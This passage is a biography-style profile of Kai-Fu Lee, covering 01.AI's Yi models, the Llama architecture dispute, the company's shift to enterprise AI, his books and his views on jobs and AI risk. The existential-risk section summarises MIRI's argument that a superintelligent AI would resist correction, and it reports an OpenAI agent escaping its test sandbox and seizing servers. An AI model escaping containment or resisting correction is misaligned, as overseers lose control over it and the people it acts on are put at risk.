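Lee announced in March 2023 that he was starting a company to build large language models. 凤凰网科技's *零一万物：大模型开放平台将逐步停止面向用户提供在线体验等相关服务* (2026) dates the founding of 01.AI to May of that year. A funding round that November valued the company at $1 billion. 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026) notes that 01.AI never officially announced that round or a second one in August 2024, reportedly worth several hundred million dollars.

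In 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), Lee says he had invested in several model companies and most had not succeeded, which made him wonder whether he should do it himself. He adds that since having cancer he no longer worries about what he might lose. 01.AI's main investors were Alibaba, which also helped it get processors, and Sinovation. Lee was running a company in which his own venture firm had a large stake, though he says the two kept their affairs clearly separate.

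### How 01.AI built Yi-34B

A large language model learns in two stages. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of general text, a costly stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a use, such as answering questions, at a much lower cost. If a company publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, the model is called open-weight, and others can download and fine-tune it without paying for pre-training.

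01.AI released its first open-weight models, Yi-34B and the smaller Yi-6B, in November 2023. The company's technical report *Yi* (2024) explains that the team chose 34 billion parameters so that the model could run on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 68 gigabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces this to 17 gigabytes, with almost no loss of accuracy in the company's tests.

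The team trained the model for longer to make up for its modest size. About one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would have made the best use of a fixed computing budget at that size, but 01.AI used 3.1 trillion, in English and Chinese. The extra training only had to be done once, and a smaller model needs less computing every time someone uses it.

Much of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed garbled, repetitive or very short pages. Trained classifiers then removed pages that were incoherent or unlike Wikipedia in quality, along with toxic material, which for 01.AI included violence, pornography and "political propaganda". Another filter used perplexity, the same measure that described the difficulty of Sphinx's grammars, to remove pages that didn't read like ordinary language. The team then removed duplicates. It preferred three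 trillion carefully filtered tokens to ten trillion lightly filtered ones, and credits the model's performance mainly to this data work. It cites Falcon, a model five times as large that scored lower on most tests, but this is weak evidence because the two models differ in more than their data.

For fine-tuning, 01.AI's engineers wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 dialogues. In early trials, this set had given better results than several hundred thousand examples from public collections. Fine-tuning took 300 steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The total was at most 79 million tokens, about 1/40,000 of the number used in pre-training.

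### Yi's results and safety measures

Yi-34B was among the best open-weight models of late 2023 and topped rankings outside China. These are some of the scores 01.AI published, in percent:

| Test | Yi-34B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 81.4 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 54.3 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
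| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 66.1 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 38.4 | 54.8 | 65.3 |

Llama 2 was an open-weight model from Meta, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were OpenAI's. 01.AI describes Yi-34B as roughly equal to GPT-3.5. Yi-34B did better on knowledge and much better in Chinese, where it also beat GPT-4, but clearly worse on reasoning and programming. The team had left most mathematics and code out of pre-training, expecting to add those skills later. The comparison is approximate because 01.AI took some scores from other publications and measured the rest itself, and different prompts can change a result considerably.

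In December 2023, the chat version of Yi-34B had a rating of 1,110 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,117 and GPT-4 Turbo 1,243. Under the site's formula, these ratings predicted that Yi would win 49% of its contests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 32% against GPT-4 Turbo. All three models are now far behind the best.

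The safety section of *Yi* is short. 01.AI filtered the training text, drew up a list of risks, including violence, self-harm, discrimination, privacy breaches and cybersecurity threats, and wrote fine-tuning examples for them. It also added prompts that imitate attempts to trick the model. It claims that these prompts "effectively improved" the model's resistance to malicious use, but gives no measurements. The team built its own test of helpfulness and harmlessness but withheld the results because they might be unfair to other models. Such training also offers limited protection in an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can undo it with further fine-tuning.

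### The dispute over Llama

Soon after the release, the developer Eric Hartford pointed out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that Yi used Llama's architecture with only two tensors, or blocks of parameters, renamed. He asked 01.AI to restore the original names so that software written for Llama would also run Yi. Others saw the renaming as an attempt to hide the design's origin, which was embarrassing for 01.AI because it had presented Yi as its own achievement.

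01.AI replied that its engineers had renamed the tensors for training experiments and neglected to change the names back. It restored the names and said it had trained the model from scratch. Lee argued that the industry had settled on a common architecture, much as app developers build for iOS or Android instead of writing their own operating systems.

*Yi*, published the following year, states that the code is "based on LLaMA's implementation" and lists the changes, which are small. 01.AI used grouped-query attention, a memory-saving method, in both sizes of Yi, while Meta had used it only in its larger Llama 2 models. 01.AI also adjusted the size of certain layers and a setting that helps the model handle long documents.

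The evidence suggests that 01.AI did not copy Meta's trained weights, which would have been more serious than reusing the architecture. Yi-34B has 60 layers and a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, and no version of it has the same dimensions as Yi-34B, so 01.AI could not simply have relabeled Meta's weights. Using a published architecture was normal practice, but 01.AI made the mistake of not clearly crediting Meta at the start.

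### Leaving the model race

In October 2024 a newer 01.AI model, Yi-Lightning, reached sixth place on Chatbot Arena. On January 2, 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba's cloud division announced a joint laboratory for industrial uses of large models. By then Lee had given up trying to build the best models, and 01.AI would stop pre-training very large ones to concentrate on smaller models and applications. Most of its model-training and infrastructure staff went to Alibaba, according to Huxiu (虎嗅).

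Lee describes this as a business decision. In *对话李开复* (宋, 2026), he says he asked how much money it would take to come first and how likely success was. Computing costs were rising, and he expected a few companies to take most of the market. He told 企业家杂志 that 01.AI had no chance of winning, so it gave up on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost any intellectual task).

The success of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable open-weight models changed the market, probably confirmed a decision that Lee had already made for reasons of cost. Many accounts link the decision to DeepSeek, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee conceded after DeepSeek. The timing only partly supports this. DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024, but R1, which made it famous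 worldwide, came out on January 20, 2025, after 01.AI had announced the laboratory. 张 (2026), in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, dates the start of the change to late 2024. DeepSeek's success also made the decision harder to reverse, because customers had little reason to pay for a new Yi model when they could download a better one for free.

Lee had told investors that the company's strength lay in doing everything itself, from training and infrastructure to applications, and he had now given up much of that. A third of the desks were empty. Lee remembers asking the remaining staff to look at him and smile when they passed him in the corridor. He ranks the period among the three darkest of his life.

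### Selling AI to businesses

In March 2025, 01.AI released Wanzhi, a platform that let companies install a model on their own computers, fine-tune it and connect it to their business software. By then, 01.AI had begun adapting other developers' models. It now customizes DeepSeek, GLM from the Beijing company Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). Customers can choose a model and switch to another later.

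Lee compares a general model to a very bright new graduate who knows nothing about the company that has just hired them. To supply that knowledge, 01.AI borrowed a method from Palantir, an American company that combines data for governments and large businesses. Engineers work at the customer's offices and build an "ontology", a structured description of the organization that includes details such as who reports to whom, who makes which decisions, and how orders, stock and customers are related. An AI agent can then look up these relationships instead of guessing them from scattered files.

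In July 2026, 01.AI launched a second platform, Wance, which uses this method to help managers make decisions. It has separate agents for chief executives, sales staff and investment managers. Lee is the company's main salesman. He says he met more than 100 chief executives in a year, half of them outside China, and that 10 to 15% of such meetings led to a sale. He prefers to deal with chief executives because he thinks that AI changes how a whole company works, and that a technology department can't impose those changes on other departments.

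01.AI's customers also include governments. It has projects with local authorities in Wuhan and Neijiang. In Kazakhstan it has worked on AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model, and on a national platform for AI education. It also has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand that uses AI on chicken farms. Lee says about half of 01.AI's revenue comes from outside China.

At the Wance launch, someone asked Lee what 01.AI would have without him. *零一万物发布会直击* (钟, 2026) reports that he said he was in good health and that he mainly made introductions and looked after key customers. He added that his staff were winning a growing share of orders by themselves, but gave no figure.

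### Orders, revenue and the move to Hangzhou

01.AI had orders worth about 500 million yuan in 2025. According to 虎嗅, Lee has said that audited revenue that year was 250 million yuan. Orders become revenue only as the company delivers the work. The figure usually given for 2026, 1.5 billion yuan, also refers to contracts rather than revenue. 宋 reported in June that contracts had already reached this amount, but in October 赵 (2026), in *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州*, still described it as a target for the year.

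Huxiu (虎嗅) doubts that the business can grow without a matching increase in staff, because the engineers tailor each system to one customer. It cites SenseTime, which also did large custom projects and lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.8 billion. Lee answers that AI has made custom software much faster to produce, so a first version may take as little as a day. 01.AI hoped to break even in 2026 and wants to become China's first profitable company of the generative AI era.

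01.AI plans to go public in Hong Kong in 2027, after one more private funding round. It first has to unwind its offshore holding structure, according to 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*, which also reports that the company had about 240 employees in July 2026. The prospectus will have to include audited accounts, which should show how much of the order book has turned into revenue.

01.AI has stopped offering its models to the public. On August 10, 2026, it closed its online platform to new users and new payments. Existing users could try models or call them from their own software until September 3, and claim refunds until December 3. The closure did not affect copies of the Yi weights that people had already downloaded.

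On October 28, 01.AI signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district, whose state funds are investing several hundred million yuan in the company. In return, 01.AI is moving its headquarters from Beijing to Linping, a manufacturing district with many potential customers. The two sides also plan a joint fund for related local businesses, according to *“牵手”零一万物总部项目 临平走出AI产业融合新路径* (涂, 刘 and 胡, 2026). Lee told 张 that Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan within a month, and that a company about to go public needed a city that understood and supported it.

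### Lee's present posts

Lee, who founded 01.AI, was still its chief executive in November 2026. He also sits on Kazakhstan's council for the development of artificial intelligence, which advises on national policy.

Lee is chairman and chief executive of Sinovation Ventures and president of its Artificial Intelligence Institute. Hua Wang is co-chief executive and managing partner, and Tina Tao is president. The firm does not specify who runs its daily business. It is unlikely to be Lee, who answered 105% when asked whether 01.AI took 90 or 95% of his energy. It is presumably Wang, as the other chief executive.

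## Books, public views on AI, and honors

### Books for general readers

Lee wrote his technical books for specialists, but he became famous in China for advice and memoir. By 2018 he had seven Chinese bestsellers, two of which had each sold more than a million copies, according to the introduction to Lee's *We Are Here To Create* (2018). His main Chinese titles for general readers are:

| Year | Title |
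|---|---|
| 2005 | *Be Your Personal Best* (做最好的自己), advice for students |
| 2006 | *A Walk Into The Future* (与未来同行) |
| 2007 | *To Student With Love* (一往情深) |
| 2009 | *Making a World of Difference* (世界因你而不同), a memoir; English edition 2011 |
| 2015 | *Seeing Life Through Death* (向死而生), on facing illness |
| 2017 | *Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能) |

Lee's cancer led him to write the 2015 book. He writes in *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence* that he used to get up twice a night to answer email. Then, in September 2013, he learned that he had stage 4 lymphoma. He came to regret putting work before his family, and this regret recurs in his later proposals for people who lose their jobs to AI.

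*AI Superpowers* (2018) made him known to English-speaking readers. It combines an argument about China and the United States with a forecast of job losses and the story of his illness. *AI 2041* (2021) contains ten stories by Chen Qiufan, a science fiction writer who had also worked at Google. After each story, Lee explains the technology in an essay. The subjects include deepfakes in Lagos, an insurance algorithm in Mumbai and job losses in San Francisco.

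*AI 2041* appears to be Lee's latest book. In *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), a talk hosted by Richard Dasher of Stanford, Lee said he wouldn't publish the book now, because he wrote it to persuade people that a very different future was coming and most now agree. He was proud to have forecast something like ChatGPT. The forecast was good but less daring than it sounds, since OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020, the year Lee says he wrote the book.

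### The US–China contest

*AI Superpowers* argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was the great discovery and that most of the remaining work lay in applying it. Competent engineers with a lot of data could then beat brilliant researchers with less. This favored China, which Lee called the Saudi Arabia of data. It had a huge online population, plenty of engineers and a supportive government, and its entrepreneurs had survived a market in which rivals copied and undercut each other.

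Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, objected in *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that data is not a single commodity like oil. He compared China and the United States on quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access, and gave American companies the advantage in diversity because they have users all over the world. When Dasher raised the question of quality at Stanford, Lee conceded that the United States may have more usable text than China for training language models, but said he had meant the data that companies collect on what people do in an app and then use to improve it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is his best example.

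A bigger problem for the book is that discovery had not ended. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. Lee says that Chinese researchers were excited, but that the big companies would not buy the processors for this work because they saw no profit in it. He tried to change their minds, in what he calls a "crusade", but failed. As he remembers it, a government-backed institute in Beijing was the first to buy 1,000 processors for the work. The practical habits that Lee had counted as a Chinese strength in *AI Superpowers* thus caused China to miss the start of the most important development in the field.

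Lee says China began catching up when ChatGPT appeared, and that three years later its models were close behind the best American ones. He now compares the American companies to four geniuses competing for a Nobel Prize, and the Chinese ones to a study group. He argues that if everyone reaches a given level within 6 to 12 months, spending a billion dollars to learn from the leaders makes more sense than spending a trillion trying to be first. He expects the United States to make most of the breakthroughs and to lead in business software, while China spreads the technology through open-weight models, consumer apps and cheap devices. This claim is more modest than the book's and better fits what has happened since 2022.

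In November 2026 he told Fortune that Chinese open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reports three American beliefs that Lee called mistaken:

- Chinese companies mainly want to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lee says they want profits.
- Open-weight models are part of a government campaign against America. Lee says they result from competition between companies that venture capital pays for.
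- American export controls on chips are the main reason Chinese companies train models cheaply. Lee says they were frugal anyway, though he also says the controls influenced their strategy.

He is most convincing on profit, since his own company stopped training large models to save money. The second answer leaves out a lot. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and 01.AI itself signed its agreement with Hangzhou's state funds about two weeks before the article appeared. State money does not prove that Beijing directs the release of open-weight models. But Lee sells systems built on those models to customers outside China, so he benefits if foreigners regard them as ordinary commercial products.

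### Censorship and surveillance

Lee used to criticize the government's internet policy openly. In January 2013 he posted on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, in support of staff at a Guangzhou newspaper who were in a standoff with censors. He also criticized the blocking of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as bad for China's competitiveness. On February 16 he summarized a *Wall Street Journal* article about how slow, unstable connections kept foreign companies from basing important work in China. Weibo then suspended him for three days.

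He was more guarded by January 2019, when Scott Pelley interviewed him for CBS's *60 Minutes*. In the transcript, *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Pelley asks about governments that use AI to crush dissent. Lee replied that his firm did not invest in this area and was not studying the problem deeply. Yet Sinovation had invested in Megvii, and the same program showed Megvii's Face++ system identifying whatever moved on a street. Megvii was blacklisted later that year for its alleged part in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. Lee's answer was evasive, although facial recognition has many other uses and an investor in China has good reason to avoid the subject of dissent.

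### How many jobs?

Lee has been forecasting heavy job losses since at least June 2017, when the New York Times published his essay. There, Lee, in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted "a wide-scale decimation of jobs" but gave no percentage. His later figures do not all measure the same thing:

| Date | Where | Forecast | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | New York Times | No figure | Jobs lost |
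| September 2018 | *AI Superpowers* | 40–50% of US jobs within 10 to 20 years | Jobs that machines could do |
| September 2018 | *AI Superpowers* | 10–25% net unemployment | Jobs lost, after delays and new jobs |
| January 2019 | *60 Minutes* | 40% of the world's jobs in 15 years | Jobs that machines could do |
| December 2026 | Fortune conference | More than 40% | Unclear |

Lee based the book's higher figure on the accounting firm PwC's estimate that 38% of American jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. He added about 10 percentage points for new companies that do without a whole type of worker, such as a lender with no loan officers. The lower figure allows for regulation, inertia and new kinds of work.

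On *60 Minutes*, Lee said that AI would "displace" about 40% of jobs. When Pelley repeated this, Lee corrected it to "displaceable" and acknowledged that it might take 25 years. Reisinger (2019) did not include the correction in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, and wrote that Lee believed robots would replace the jobs. The article came out on January 10, three days before the broadcast date listed in AI Superpowers' *Video Library*, so Reisinger presumably worked from an advance excerpt.

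Employment figures can test a forecast of lost jobs, but they can't refute a claim that machines could do the work, since employers may keep people on for years after machines can do their jobs.

On December 2, 2026, Lee called 40% "a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* that he sees the greatest risk in analysis, brainstorming and strategy, along with much of the work of carrying out plans. In 2017 he was right that office work was in danger but misjudged which parts would last, calling AI poorly suited to creativity and planning and naming trial lawyers as an example of safer work.

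Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, disagreed with the 2017 essay because he thought AI had a long way to go before it could cause such a crisis, as Bownds (2017) notes in *The real threat of artificial intelligence*. The technology has since moved much closer to what Lee expected, but so far mass unemployment has not arrived, nearly eight years into the 15-year period he gave on television.

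Ganglani compares Lee's estimate with a September 2026 report from the McKinsey Global Institute, which projects that the United States will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and gain about 41 million. The losses would equal a little over a fifth of today's roughly 160 million jobs. This is also a forecast, and it covers only one country, but it contradicts Lee's 2017 claim that AI, unlike earlier technologies, would not replace the jobs it destroyed. The report gives more support to his view of the hardship involved. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and McKinsey expects only one in seven displaced workers to move smoothly into a new job.

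### What Lee would do about it

Lee argued in 2017 that retraining would not be enough, because the safest skilled jobs were hard to train people for and society needed only so many bartenders. He proposed "service jobs of love," such as taking an older person to the doctor or mentoring at an orphanage. A conditional basic income would pay for them, going to people in need who trained for new work or committed to a certain number of hours of service.

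*AI Superpowers* develops this into a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who care for others, serve their community or study. *AI Superpowers Kai Fu Lee*, an online summary of the book, quotes it as calling universal basic income a "painkiller". Lee objects that money alone does not give people a purpose. Unlike an unconditional payment, the stipend would require the government to decide what counts as useful care and to check that people do it.

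Lee has argued since 2017 that high taxes on successful AI companies would cover the cost. He repeated this in December 2026, along with his warning that poor countries will have few AI fortunes to tax. In the 2017 essay, he suggested that these countries might have to depend on aid from China or the United States and, in return, let that country's AI companies profit from their users.

At Stanford, he advised people looking for work now to build social skills and go into services that depend on human contact, including sales, teaching and tourism. He thinks people will trust other people more than AI for at least a generation or two, though he thinks this may eventually change.

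Lee has a financial interest in automation. He disclosed in the 2017 essay that his firm had invested in a company able to make millions of loans with almost no human involvement, and 01.AI now sells AI agents to businesses. In the December 2026 interview he said a company could add "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300". Dramatic forecasts like this are good advertising for such a business. But his tax proposal would cost him money, which makes it harder to dismiss his concern for displaced workers as salesmanship.

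### Existential risk

*AI Superpowers* gives two main reasons for thinking that superintelligence is far off. First, AI still lacked common sense, planning, the ability to apply knowledge from one subject to another, and anything like emotion or self-awareness. Second, breakthroughs as large as deep learning come only once in several decades, so it was a mistake to extrapolate from a few years of rapid progress. Lee saw job losses as the nearer danger because they required no new breakthrough. He nevertheless wrote that people should not build AGI until they had solved the problems of control and safety.

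Lee said on *60 Minutes* that AGI was more than 30 years away and would "possibly never" arrive. He said he believed in "the sanctity of our soul" and saw no way to explain love and compassion as computation. *AI 2041* repeats the argument that AGI would probably need a dozen more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, while the field had produced only one in over 60 years.

He has shortened his timeline greatly since then. In TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee* (2023), he said that AGI had arrived by some measures and was "within grasp" by others. In *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee*, a podcast recorded in 2025 and released in May 2026, he predicted that AI would do Nobel-level work within three to four years, or by 2028 or 2029. In October 2025 he expected AI to surpass 90% of people at 90% of tasks in about five years. This standard is easier to meet than his 2017 definition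 of general AI, which included self-awareness and feeling, but the change in definition explains only part of the shift from "hundreds of years, if ever" to about five years.

He has also become more worried about safety. He told TIME that people might use AI to create weapons or manipulate others, and that regulators needed to do much more. He gave his sharpest warning at Digital Bridge, a technology conference in Kazakhstan, where he appeared on October 2, 2025 (The Astana Times, *‘Capture Moment,’ Says Kai-Fu Lee on Kazakhstan’s AI Ambitions*). According to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025), he said that the big companies were racing ahead without proper testing and might cause a crisis large enough to shock the industry. He feared that criminals would get hold of superintelligent models, or that someone would use them to control society as in *1984*. He proposed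 lawsuits and rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause, much as credit card companies pay for fraud and so have a reason to prevent it.

Lee is calmer about the gradual loss of human oversight. When a listener at Stanford asked whether AI would take over as overseer, he answered, "Absolutely yes, but not very fast and not all at once". His example was a trading fund he has invested in, where engineers build a single model that makes all the trades. A year later he said that every important task given to AI needs a person who answers for the result, because AI "can't take accountability". The two statements are hard to reconcile if some work already has too much detail for people to oversee, as he also said at Stanford.

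Lee has changed his views on when powerful AI will arrive and how carelessly companies are building it. He still talks mainly about misuse and accidents, and has not adopted the view that AI itself might turn against human control and cause extinction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, makes the most forceful case for that view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing limits AI to human ability, that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals of its own, and that present training methods cannot reliably give it the right goals. Such a system would have reason to resist correction and take resources that people need to live. MIRI's researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

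Lee's remarks on *60 Minutes* do not answer this argument, because it does not depend on AI having a soul, feeling love or being aware of itself. His best reply in 2018 was that there was plenty of time, and he has since withdrawn it. The legal remedies he proposes don't help much either. A credit card company that has to pay for fraud learns to prevent it, but after human extinction nobody would be left to learn or to sue.

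MIRI is more confident than anyone can demonstrate, but recent events make loss of control harder to treat as science fiction. *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事* (何涛, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its isolated environment during a safety test and took over some of Hugging Face's servers. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. His estimate is a personal judgment, but even a far smaller chance would justify giving the risk of extinction priority over unemployment.

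Some in China share the concern. Zeng Yi of Renmin University told a Beijing forum in July 2026 that the risk of extinction had always existed, because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses (华侨网, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, finds that the leaders of American labs have written a series of essays on what could go wrong, while their Chinese counterparts have not. Lee's warning in Kazakhstan was therefore somewhat unusual for the head of a Chinese company, though he had little to lose by giving it, since 01.AI had already left the race he was criticizing.

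### Honors

| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Fellow | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) |
| 2013 | TIME 100, the most influential people in the world | TIME |
| 2018 | Asian Business Leader | Asia House, London |
| 2023 | TIME100 AI, the most influential people in AI | TIME |
| By 2019 | Honorary doctorate | Carnegie Mellon University |
| By 2019 | Honorary doctorate | City University of Hong Kong |

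The 2023 list was TIME's first for AI, and Lee's biographies mention no later appearance on it. Milken Institute's *Dr. Kai-Fu Lee* (2019) lists both doctorates but not their years.

Lee was co-chair of the World Economic Forum's AI council, which first met in May 2019, though some accounts call him its chairman. Milken Institute and Sinovation's *Kai-Fu Lee* both list him as co-chair, and Dasher used that title in the past tense in December 2025. His fellow co-chair was Brad Smith of Microsoft, the company that opposed Lee in the 2005 lawsuit.
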